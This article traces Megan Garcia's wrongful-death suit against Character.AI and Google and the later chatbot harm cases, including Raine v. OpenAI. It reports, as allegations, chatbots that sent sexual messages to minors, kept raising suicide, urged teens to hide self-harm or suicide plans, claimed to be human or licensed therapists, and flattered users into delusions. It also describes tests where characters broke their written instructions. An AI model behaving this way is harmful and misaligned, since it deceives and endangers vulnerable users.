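# How Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI shaped later AI chatbot harm cases

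## Garcia's complaint and the legal theory behind it

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had used Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI-generated characters, for the previous ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a case page by one of the two organisations that represent her, describes the suit as the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. In January 2026, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reported an agreement to settle. No jury weighed her evidence, so the claims below about Sewell's use of the app and the companies' conduct are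 allegations.

Character.AI is a companion chatbot service, whose chatbots act as friends, partners or fictional characters. Character Technologies, a California startup, launched it in September 2022. Users pick a ready-made character or create one by supplying a name, a greeting and a description. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies, then writes the character's side of the conversation. The service is free, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for faster replies and extra features. According to the complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times, and its app-store age rating was 12+ until about July 2024, when it changed to 17+.

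Garcia is a lawyer. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), given before a US Senate subcommittee, describes Sewell as a quiet, kind boy who as a child had wanted to build rockets. Her complaint dates his first use of the app to 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit the school basketball team. He later paid for the subscription with his snack money. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one named Daenerys. Garcia alleges that the chatbots sent him sexual and romantic messages although he had given his age, and that the Daenerys chatbot kept bringing up suicide after he first mentioned it. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. He found it five days later, and in the last exchange before his death the chatbot asked him to "come home".

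Garcia's evidence that the app caused Sewell's decline had a gap. The therapist who saw him five times in late 2023 did not know about Character.AI. She or he diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and talked to his parents about dopamine and social media addiction. Garcia relied on that assessment as a sign of some kind of addiction and argued that the app was its real source. The timing and the final messages support her, but a jury would still have had to infer that the app caused his decline.

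### The legal terms

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the reasoning for this rule to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who held that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because injured people are "powerless to protect themselves". A negligence claim does require proof of carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm.

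A design defect is a flaw in a product's design rather than in a single copy of it. Failure to warn is a claim that the maker did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known about. A plaintiff can bring either claim in strict liability or in negligence, which is why Garcia's complaint has four such counts. Under negligence per se, the plaintiff shows negligence by pointing to the breach of a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm. When the injured person has died, wrongful death claims cover the family's own loss, and the estate or successors can pursue survival claims, which are those the dead person could have brought.

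Chatbot makers have two main defences. The First Amendment defence is the argument that chatbot output is protected speech, so the maker cannot be liable for it. Section 230 is a US statute that protects online services from liability for content that others supply. A defendant usually raises these defences in a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early because the facts alleged, even if true, would not support the claims. California state courts call their version a demurrer. They also have a coordinated proceeding (JCCP), which puts similar cases from several counties before one judge. A dismissal with prejudice, common after a settlement, means the plaintiff cannot bring the same claims again.

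### Turning a conversation into a design

Everything Garcia complained of reached her son as words on a screen, and American courts have rarely let people sue over words as defective products. Judge Anne Conway collected the precedents in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), her ruling on the motions to dismiss in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Courts had refused to treat the ideas in violent video games, films and *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products, even where a family blamed them for a death. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by a free-speech group critical of the ruling, summarises the company's position that the First Amendment bars this suit, as it has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

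Garcia's lawyers answered that the defect was in how the company had built the chatbot rather than in what it said. In their March 2025 brief, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, they argued that the defendants designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, "would do these things". On this theory, the harmful messages resulted from the defect, much as a crash results from bad brakes.

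The complaint lists many design choices, some of which make the characters seem human. Characters stutter and write "Uhm". Three dots appear while a reply is coming, as if someone were typing, and the screen looks like an ordinary messaging app. A voice feature adds tone and inflection. Many characters insist they are real people if a user asks. Garcia alleges that none of this was necessary, that the company chose it because it keeps people talking, and that a 14-year-old was especially likely to be deceived. She also alleges that the app had no real age check, no parental controls, no easy way to report harm and no option to exclude sexual content. As alternatives, she proposed an adults-only service, a mandatory subscription fee as a rough age barrier, clear warnings inside the app, and the removal of the human-like features.

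Garcia needed a separate argument on Section 230 because users create many of the characters, so her lawyers ran tests to support one. In June 2024, a tester using an account registered to a 13-year-old created a character based on Beth Dutton of the television series *Yellowstone*, with a written instruction that she would never kiss or be sexual with anyone. Within a few exchanges, the character "kissed" the tester. Another character, instructed never to curse, supplied a list of curse words on request. Garcia inferred that the company's model controls the output whatever a user specifies, and argued that the text is therefore the company's own content, which Section 230 does not protect. The tests ran for about two hours, too short to show much about how often characters break their instructions, but a few examples may be enough to support the point about control.

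This strategy creates a tension, because the more firmly a plaintiff says that the company itself produced the words, the more the case seems to be about the company's speech. Some of the proposed fixes also affect speech more directly than others. An age check or a reporting button works the same way whatever the chatbot says, while a rule against "I think" or expressions of emotion governs how it talks. The complaint also discusses the content of particular conversations at length. Whether the chatbot's design can be separated from its speech became a central question in the May 2025 ruling.

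### The eleven counts

The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* has eleven counts.

| Count | Claim | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| I | Strict liability, failure to warn | All |
| II | Strict liability, design defect | Character Technologies, Google |
| III | Negligence per se | Character Technologies |
| IV | Negligence, failure to warn | Character Technologies |
| V | Negligence, design defect | Character Technologies |
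| VI | Intentional infliction of emotional distress | All |
| VII | Wrongful death | All |
| VIII | Survivor action | All |
| IX | Unjust enrichment | All |
| X | Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | All |
| XI | Loss of consortium (a child's companionship) | All |

To establish strict liability, Garcia first had to show that an app is a product. Florida follows a standard legal text whose examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair. She pleaded that every copy of the app is uniform, that the company mass-markets it, and that Shazeer had called the business "a product first company". She then had to show that the app's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the death.

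A failure-to-warn claim requires showing that the lack of a warning caused the injury, which a plaintiff who already knew the risk or never read the label cannot do. Garcia pleaded that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known of its dangers, and that a warning was clearly feasible because the app's age rating was later raised.

The negligence counts required a duty of care, which is harder to establish in a suicide case than in most others. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that, under Florida law, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone from harming himself unless it has taken custody or control of that person. A duty can also arise when a defendant creates a foreseeable risk that it is in a position to control. Garcia alleged that the founders had known the risks since their years at Google, and that a company seeking out minors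 owed those minors extra care.

Garcia's negligence per se count rests on Florida's Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act, not on a law about suicide. The provision at issue in the amended complaint forbids anyone from intentionally simulating sexual activity live online when they know, or should know, that a child under 16 is watching. Garcia had to show that the provision was violated, that Sewell was the kind of person it was meant to protect, and that his injury was the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

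A claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct that is intentional or reckless and causes severe distress. The defendants argued that they had not directed any conduct at Garcia herself, and the court dismissed the claim in its May 2025 ruling.

The wrongful death and survivor counts determine who recovers for what, but rely on the other claims to establish fault. The complaint's labels are confusing because the "wrongful death" count seeks mainly Sewell's subscription and treatment costs, while the "survivor action" seeks lost support, mental suffering and funeral expenses, which are closer to a family's own loss. Loss of consortium covers the loss of a child's company and affection.

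Unjust enrichment requires that the defendant knowingly accepted a benefit that would be unfair to keep. Garcia named two such benefits, the subscription fees and Sewell's intimate conversations, which she alleges the company used to train its model. The remedies she sought extend to "algorithmic disgorgement", a court order to delete models built on improperly obtained data. The consumer-protection count requires a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. It concerns characters that claimed to be human, including some that posed as licensed therapists.

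Garcia amended the complaint on 9 November 2024, and the defendants tried to have this version dismissed. A further amendment in July 2025 added Sewell's father as a plaintiff and dropped Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Why the founders and Google were defendants

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built conversational AI at Google before they founded Character Technologies in November 2021. Garcia alleges that Google had refused to release their chatbot on safety grounds, that the two left to get around Google's safety rules, and that they personally designed and directed Character.AI. In August 2024, Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both men in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Garcia describes the remaining company as a shell with nothing of lasting value. A judgment against the startup alone might have been hard to collect, though Garcia does not give this as her reason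 for suing Google.

Google did not distribute the app, so Garcia's lawyers needed another basis for holding it liable. They alleged that it had supplied money, staff, technology and computing power, and came to rely on two doctrines. Under the first, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. The second, aiding and abetting, requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it.

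Shazeer disputes much of this. In a sworn declaration that Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, he denies founding the company to develop dangerous technology and states that its model used no proprietary Google code or data. He adds that the company got most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023. He and De Freitas also contested whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them as individuals.

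### Where the theory came from

The design argument Garcia's lawyers used predates her case. Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center in Seattle, was founded in 2021 in response to social media's harm to young people. The Tech Justice Law Project, where Jain works, brings cases on behalf of people harmed by technology. In a November 2025 memorandum in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), from the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, the two organisations say they both apply traditional product liability concepts to design defects in technology. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology design, is often mentioned in connection with the case but is not among the counsel on the complaint.

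Lawyers in the social media cases had sued over the platforms' features rather than users' posts. By the time Garcia filed, the results were mixed. In 2023, a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product. That same year, the federal judge overseeing the nationwide social media addiction litigation allowed product claims over particular functions because they resembled tangible goods more than ideas. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats Garcia's case as an extension of that reasoning to a chatbot. Goldman, a critic, does the same in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, which places the case among the growing number of "online addiction" suits and warns that early wins may offer false hope.

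The borrowing is visible in the complaint's passage on the adolescent brain, which cites an article about social media. Yet Garcia's lawyers also insisted that Character.AI "is not a social media product" and that their case had nothing to do with the platforms in the federal litigation. They had good reason to draw this distinction, since a social media company can say that other people wrote the harmful posts, whereas Character Technologies' own model generated nearly everything Sewell read.

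These origins make it harder to tell what later plaintiffs took from Garcia. Useful evidence includes whether a suit has the same lawyers, brings the same claims, or relies on the ruling in her case. Shared lawyers are good evidence that a theory passed from one case to the next, though not that it fits the new facts. Similar claims are weaker evidence, since anyone could have taken strict liability and failure to warn from the social media suits or from an ordinary product case. A closer match, such as the same complaint about human-like mannerisms, is stronger evidence. Reliance on the ruling is the most direct evidence, but it is available only for arguments made after May 2025.

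## The other families' suits against Character.AI and the joint settlement

Seven weeks after Garcia sued, her lawyers filed a second case against the same defendants on behalf of two children who were still alive. *A.F. and A.R. v. Character Technologies* began on 9 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. Three more families sued in September 2025. None of these cases reached a ruling on whether a chatbot can be a defective product, and the settlement that ended Garcia's case also covered them.

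### The Texas suit

The older child, J.F., was 17 and has high-functioning autism. His parents allowed no social media, limited his screen time and set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+, so in April 2023, when he was 15, he could download it without asking them. According to the families' complaint, *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence* (2024), he then almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds, had panic attacks and began to harm himself. He attacked his mother when she took his phone in late October 2023. About a week later, she found his Character.AI conversations.

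She alleges that the characters introduced J.F. to self-harm, talked him out of showing his parents the injuries, turned him against the family's church and sent him sexual messages. One message presented killing his parents as an understandable reaction to limits on screen time. The family had only the screenshots it could capture, because the defendants held the full logs. But in one of them, a character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and told him to call a hotline.

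B.R., the younger child, was 11. She had first seen the app at nine, when an older child showed it to her, and used it for almost two years. Her mother alleges that it exposed her to sexual conversations and caused her to develop sexualised behaviour early. There is much less evidence in her case. The account of her use is little more than a page long and quotes no messages.

Because both children were alive, the lawyers dropped Garcia's wrongful death, survivor and loss of consortium counts. They kept the other eight, replacing Florida's consumer-protection statute with Texas's. They also added a count against Google for aiding and abetting, and another under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. The privacy count could help only B.R., and probably not much, because Congress left enforcement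 of that law to the Federal Trade Commission and the states.

In some respects the Texas families had a better case than Garcia. The objection that defeated her emotional distress claim was weaker here because the children who received the messages were themselves the claimants. The failure-to-warn claim also had a more concrete basis. J.F.'s mother did not know he had the app, but she had set his phone to restrict apps by age rating, and the phone allowed it because it was rated 12+.

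Besides compensation, the families asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show they had fixed the defects. They also sought filters on self-harm content, tracking of the data collected from minors and, like Garcia, the deletion of models built on improperly obtained data.

The lawyers almost certainly worked from Garcia's complaint. The later complaint's cover page carries her Florida case number, and two of its counts ask for "wrongful death damages" although nobody in that case had died. Most of the safer designs it proposes also come from hers, including an adults-only service and the removal of human-like speech habits. The lawyers also cited the new safeguards Character.AI launched on the day Garcia sued as proof that such measures had been easy to build all along.

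### Arbitration

The defendants tried to move the Texas case out of court. J.F.'s mother, testifying as "Jane Doe" before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, said the company relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which required private arbitration and capped its liability at $100 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The plaintiffs' complaint had already disaffirmed any agreement the children had made, relying on the general rule that minors can cancel most contracts.

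Judge Roy Payne still sent the case to arbitration in April 2025, granting the defendants' requests, as MLex reported in *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). His brief written order referred only to reasons he had given orally. J.F.'s mother told the senators that the company then refused to take part in the arbitration it had demanded. She also said it had compelled her son to give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of those treating him. Garcia's case involved no such deposition, but it also lacked testimony from the person who had used the app.

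One of the two families later obtained a partial award from the arbitrator and asked the court to resume its case, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). The arbitrator had found that the claims fell outside the arbitration clause. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge lifted the stay for that child in October 2025. The family had spent six months winning the right to be in court, and the settlement followed less than three months later. This timing partly explains why the one substantive ruling came from Florida.

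### The September 2025 suits

On 15 September 2025, three families sued in federal court, two in Colorado and one in New York. They blamed Character.AI and Google for harms that included a suicide, a suicide attempt and exposure to sexual content, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta brought one of the Colorado cases over the death of their 13-year-old daughter, Juliana. TruLaw's *AI Suicide Lawsuit*, a law firm's page, says she died by suicide within months of opening an account. Her parents allege she became emotionally dependent on a chatbot that sent her romantic and sexual messages, according to *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, another law firm's guide for families.

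Juliana died in 2023, before Sewell Setzer, but her parents sued almost a year after Garcia. By then, Garcia's lawyers had shown that a product claim against a chatbot maker could survive a motion to dismiss. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Garcia's case encouraged theirs. J.F.'s mother gave direct evidence of Garcia's influence on the Texas case when she told the Senate that learning about Garcia "gave me the courage" to sue.

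| | Garcia | Texas suit | September 2025 suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court | Middle District of Florida | Eastern District of Texas | Colorado (Montoya and one other); New York (one) |
| Filed | 22 October 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 15 September 2025 |
| Lawyers | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law Project | Same two groups | Social Media Victims Law Center |
| Defendants | Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google, Alphabet | Same five | Same five |
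| Main claims | Design defect, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive practices | As Garcia's without the death claims; adds children's privacy and aiding and abetting | Design defect, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive practices |
| Injury alleged | Death of a 14-year-old | Self-harm, violence and mental decline (J.F.); early sexualised behaviour (B.R.) | Death of a 13-year-old (Montoya); a suicide attempt and sexual content (the others) |
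| Outcome | Settled; dismissed with prejudice 15 October 2026 | Settled; dismissed with prejudice 21 October 2026 | Settled; Montoya and New York cases dismissed with prejudice October 2026 |

The claims listed for the September suits come from TruLaw's summary of the chatbot cases as a group, so they show the general type of claim rather than each family's exact counts. The overlap with Garcia is unsurprising because these families had the same law firm and were suing the same companies over the same app. Their suits covered a wider range of injuries and added the argument that the app could harm a child who survived.

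### How the family cases ended

On 7 January 2026, the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed in mediation to settle but had not completed the final agreement. Judge Conway dismissed the case the same day. The parties had 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Similar filings that week covered the Texas, Colorado and New York suits, bringing the total to five cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center told Legal Newsline that, as of 13 January, it had settled every claim it had filed against Character Technologies, the founders and Google.

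The deal took nine months to complete. Settlements that bind a child or a dead person's estate commonly need a court's approval, and this one had many claimants. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey compiled from court dockets, the New York plaintiff's notice of dismissal describes a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", which a California probate court approved in July 2026. A referee then approved each individual settlement on 11 October.

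Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the next day. On 15 October, Garcia and Sewell's father gave notice that they were dismissing their case with prejudice, having received "all required court approvals". The Texas case ended the same way on 21 October, on a joint motion. Moen also lists Montoya's case and the New York case among the October dismissals.

A family that had not been paid by 12 October could have become one more creditor of an insolvent company. Google and the founders, who had also settled, were not in bankruptcy and may have been another source of payment. The settlement terms are confidential, and the dockets do not show who paid, how much or when.

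### What the settlement gave and withheld

Settling spared the families the risk of losing at trial. Garcia would have had to prove to a jury that the app caused her son's death, and then defend any verdict on appeal. J.F. would have faced more questioning. The bankruptcy makes the decision look even better, since a later verdict against Character Technologies might have been worth very little.

Later plaintiffs got much less from the settlement. They have no trial record and cannot cite a jury finding that the app was defective or caused a death. Garcia told the Senate hearing that Character Technologies had claimed her son's last messages as confidential trade secrets, and that her lawyers had seen them but she had not been allowed to. A trial might have made some of that material public, along with internal documents about what the companies knew. Without one, other families must seek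 the same evidence again.

The settlement also ended any prospect of an appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Character Technologies would normally have had to wait for a final judgment, which the settlement prevented. The May 2025 ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary decision. Later plaintiffs lost the chance of a binding precedent but avoided the risk of a higher court rejecting the theory. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary whose author believes the First Amendment protects chatbot output, lists what remains in dispute: whether chatbots are products, what causes a suicide, and whether the output is protected speech.

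No court ordered Character.AI to change its service. The company voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chatbot features, and a new owner could lift those limits.

### Kentucky's suit

The families' settlement did not bind state governments. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, the first state to do so, and Pennsylvania followed in May. In October 2026, Kentucky disclosed parts of its complaint that it had redacted. The state alleges that in 2025 chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user complained to the company about a chatbot's abusive replies. According to the complaint, some of the users were children, but it does not give their ages or explain the circumstances of each conversation.

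These conversations took place after Garcia had sued and the company had announced new safeguards, so Character.AI would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. A state enforcing its consumer laws also does not usually have to prove that a product caused a particular death, as Garcia would have had to. Oberoi tried the app in October 2026 and could not reproduce the behaviour, but this was a small test of a service that had since changed, so it is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025.

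### Bankruptcy and the claims still open

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it was seeking a buyer under court supervision and would close the platform if it received no suitable bid. It expected the sale to finish by the end of November or early December. It had already agreed to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

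The lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy but were probably not the main cause, since the company's finances would have put it in trouble without them. The company told the court that its high costs, together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to support the business. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites 404 Media's reporting on the chief executive's declaration.

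The bankruptcy affects how much people with open claims can recover. A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most private suits against the company. Injured people can file claims in the bankruptcy, but they generally share whatever remains after secured lenders are paid. A buyer can often acquire the business free of its old liabilities. This could affect families outside the January settlement, such as clients of other firms. Gibbs Mura's *AI Chatbot Child & Teen Harm Lawsuit News*, for example, announces the firm's suit against Character.AI over harm to a teenager's mental health.

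The pause does not automatically protect Google or the founders, which makes them more important as defendants. Google has denied responsibility, arguing in Garcia's case that it neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and supplying it with services is not aiding and abetting. The case settled before that argument could be tested at trial.

States are in a stronger position than families because the automatic pause has an exception for governments enforcing their laws. Kentucky can probably still seek an order about the company's conduct, though it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for privacy and child-safety protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They were concerned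 about the private conversations a buyer would acquire, including children's, and reserved the right to challenge the sale. Several of these states had begun investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued.

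## Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Garcia's lawyers could argue that Character.AI's chatbot harmed her son by working as intended, because it was built to act as a friend or lover. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that people use for tasks such as schoolwork and writing, so the Raines' lawyers had to explain how it became a companion and why that was a design fault.

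### What the Raines allege

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. According to Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), which the firm filed with the Tech Justice Law Project, he asked it about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and empty, and in December he mentioned suicide. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his plans from his family. By March 2025 he was using it for nearly four hours a day. He died on 11 April.

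In their complaint, the Raines blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The model stored personal details in a memory that was on by default. It used phrases such as "I understand", flattered and agreed with users (a tendency known as sycophancy), and often ended its replies by inviting them to say more. Garcia had similarly objected to Character.AI characters that say "I think" or express emotion. Memory and sycophancy are more specific to ChatGPT, and they help explain how an assistant that wasn't marketed as a confidant could become one.

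Some of the strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own monitoring. Its moderation system allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. The Raines argue that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics. The comparison is good evidence of feasibility, but it is less clear that cutting off a person in crisis is the safer response. According to the complaint, the last image Adam uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk, which suggests that the system sometimes failed to detect danger, a separate fault from detecting it and doing nothing.

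The Raines also say OpenAI rushed the release. They allege, based on press reports and statements by former employees, that chief executive Sam Altman moved the launch to the day before a Google event and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. OpenAI's written rules for the model allegedly required it to refuse self-harm requests, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant.

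In August 2025, OpenAI published scores for how well GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100% on single questions but only 73.5% in longer conversations, which were closer to the way Adam used it. OpenAI published the scores more than a year after launching the model in May 2024, so they are better evidence of a defect than of what the company knew at launch.

### How the claims compare with Garcia's

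| | Garcia | Raine | Seven suits of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect and failure to warn, in strict liability and negligence | Yes | Yes | All seven |
| Negligence per se | Florida law on sexual exploitation of children online | No | Four suits, under California's law against aiding suicide |
| Consumer protection | Florida's deceptive practices act | California's Unfair Competition Law | Same California law |
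| Wrongful death and survival claims | Yes | Yes | The four suits over deaths |
| Emotional distress and unjust enrichment | Yes | No | No |
| Individuals sued | The two founders | Altman, plus unnamed employees and investors | Altman |

The four main product claims are the same in every column, but some of the smaller overlaps are better evidence of how Garcia's lawsuit influenced Raine. Both families asked for court orders to delete models built on children's conversations. Garcia had complained of characters posing as licensed therapists, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. Both suits also named the people who ran the companies. The Raines avoided the dispute over jurisdiction that Garcia had with Character.AI's founders, because Altman lives in California.

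The Raines' design claim may still be harder to win. California courts can find a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A general-purpose assistant has many benefits, and limiting it to adults, as Garcia proposed for Character.AI, would be drastic because students use it for homework. The Raines instead ask for age verification, parental controls, warnings and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

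The family's *First Amended Complaint* kept the same seven claims but accused OpenAI of more serious conduct. The original complaint described contradictory rules written in a hurry. Edelson PC, the family's law firm, now alleges that just before the launch, OpenAI tried to keep users engaged by removing a rule that required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. If the firm can prove that, it will have a better argument for the punitive damages the Raines had sought from the start.

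OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and cited risk factors that predated his use of the chatbot, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. The company also relied on Section 230 and argued that he had misused the service. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's statement that the chatbot directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

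The Raines themselves allege that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources and then continued the conversation, so that figure contradicts their complaint less than it seems to. A jury would have to decide whether the referrals were enough. The full transcripts might help settle the point, but OpenAI filed them under seal. The earlier risk factors raise the same doubt about causation as Sewell's diagnosis did in Garcia's case.

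### Who originated the OpenAI cases

Garcia's lawyers say that Raine grew out of their work. In November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center asked California to coordinate the ChatGPT cases. In their supporting memorandum, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's later order, they wrote that Tech Justice Law began preparing the first suit against OpenAI in the summer of 2025 and that the suit "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims". "Findings" presumably means what the lawyers had learned, since no court had found any facts. Tech Justice Law then brought in Edelson PC, a Chicago firm known for privacy cases, and worked on every part of the original complaint. It later left the case to Edelson, but the memorandum does not explain why.

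Edelson, by contrast, says on its website that when AI companies began hurting people, "the playbook didn't exist. So we wrote it." The page mentions neither Garcia nor Tech Justice Law.

Both accounts are self-interested. Edelson's is advertising, and the memorandum is a brief by lawyers who wanted their cases coordinated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, calls the motion "a partisan presentation". The memorandum is also careless. It dates Raine to August 2026, gives Joshua Enneking's age as both 32 and 26, and lists wrongful death claims for two plaintiffs who are alive.

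Still, the memorandum is more convincing on the main point. The Raine complaint's cover confirms that Tech Justice Law was joint counsel, and Garcia had sued a chatbot maker on the same product liability theory ten months earlier. Edelson can fairly claim to have filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. The public record doesn't show which firm wrote which part of the complaint, but Edelson may also deserve credit for the material on GPT-4o's launch, testing and moderation data, which couldn't have come from a case about Character.AI.

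Raine in turn influenced Garcia's lawyers. Their memorandum describes the defects in all the ChatGPT cases with a passage taken almost word for word from the Raine complaint, including a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". By then they were drawing on Garcia's case for the legal theory and on Raine for the facts about OpenAI.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the two organisations filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in Los Angeles and San Francisco, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm. Four suits concerned people who had died: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joe Ceccanti, 48, and Enneking. Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks sued over their own injuries. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the lawyers' allegation that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously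 sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

Lacey was the only minor among the seven, so Garcia's arguments about the adolescent brain, parental controls and age ratings did not help the other six. The adult cases depend more on the claim that a sycophantic chatbot, by agreeing with everything a vulnerable person says, can draw them into a false belief and keep them believing it.

The memorandum calls the resulting injury "AI-related delusional disorder" and attributes it to users in all the cases, including Adam Raine. It is the only injury listed for Brooks. Garcia had alleged that her son was deceived about whether he was talking to a machine, but not that the app had made him delusional.

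Causation will probably be the hardest part of these claims. The memorandum cites psychiatric papers for the view that chatbots can reinforce delusions. That general evidence does not show that a chatbot reinforced a particular plaintiff's delusions, and the plaintiff might have become ill anyway. The lawyers expected to need about 15 expert witnesses for the eight cases and thought that challenges to the experts from both sides were "virtually inevitable".

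The four suits over deaths added negligence per se, based on California Penal Code section 401(a), which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Shamblin's parents also relied on the state's manslaughter law. The Raines had cited section 401(a) too, but only within their unfair competition claim, where they sought restitution and a court order. Using the law to prove negligence could lead to compensation for the death itself.

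The statute fits the injury much better than the one Garcia used, but it requires deliberate conduct. The families may have to show that OpenAI, rather than its software, deliberately encouraged a suicide, and releasing a model too early does not clearly meet that standard. The allegation that OpenAI removed a safety rule on purpose would help their case, though doing so to keep users engaged would still fall short of intending their deaths.

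### Coordination in San Francisco

The seven plaintiffs asked for a single judge to hear their cases and Raine. All eight cases concerned the same model and almost the same defendants, and separate judges might have given conflicting answers to the same legal questions. OpenAI filed a brief in support, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed the request.

The bank is the executor for Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs about her. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* identifies the bank's lawyers as Edelson PC, so both opponents were clients of the same firm, and the disagreement was mainly between two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers.

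The order does not give either side's reasons, but some are easy to guess. Coordination would save OpenAI from handing over the same documents and producing the same witnesses a dozen times. The Raines had the oldest case and risked having to wait for the newer ones. Edelson risked sharing control of it with the organisation that had left.

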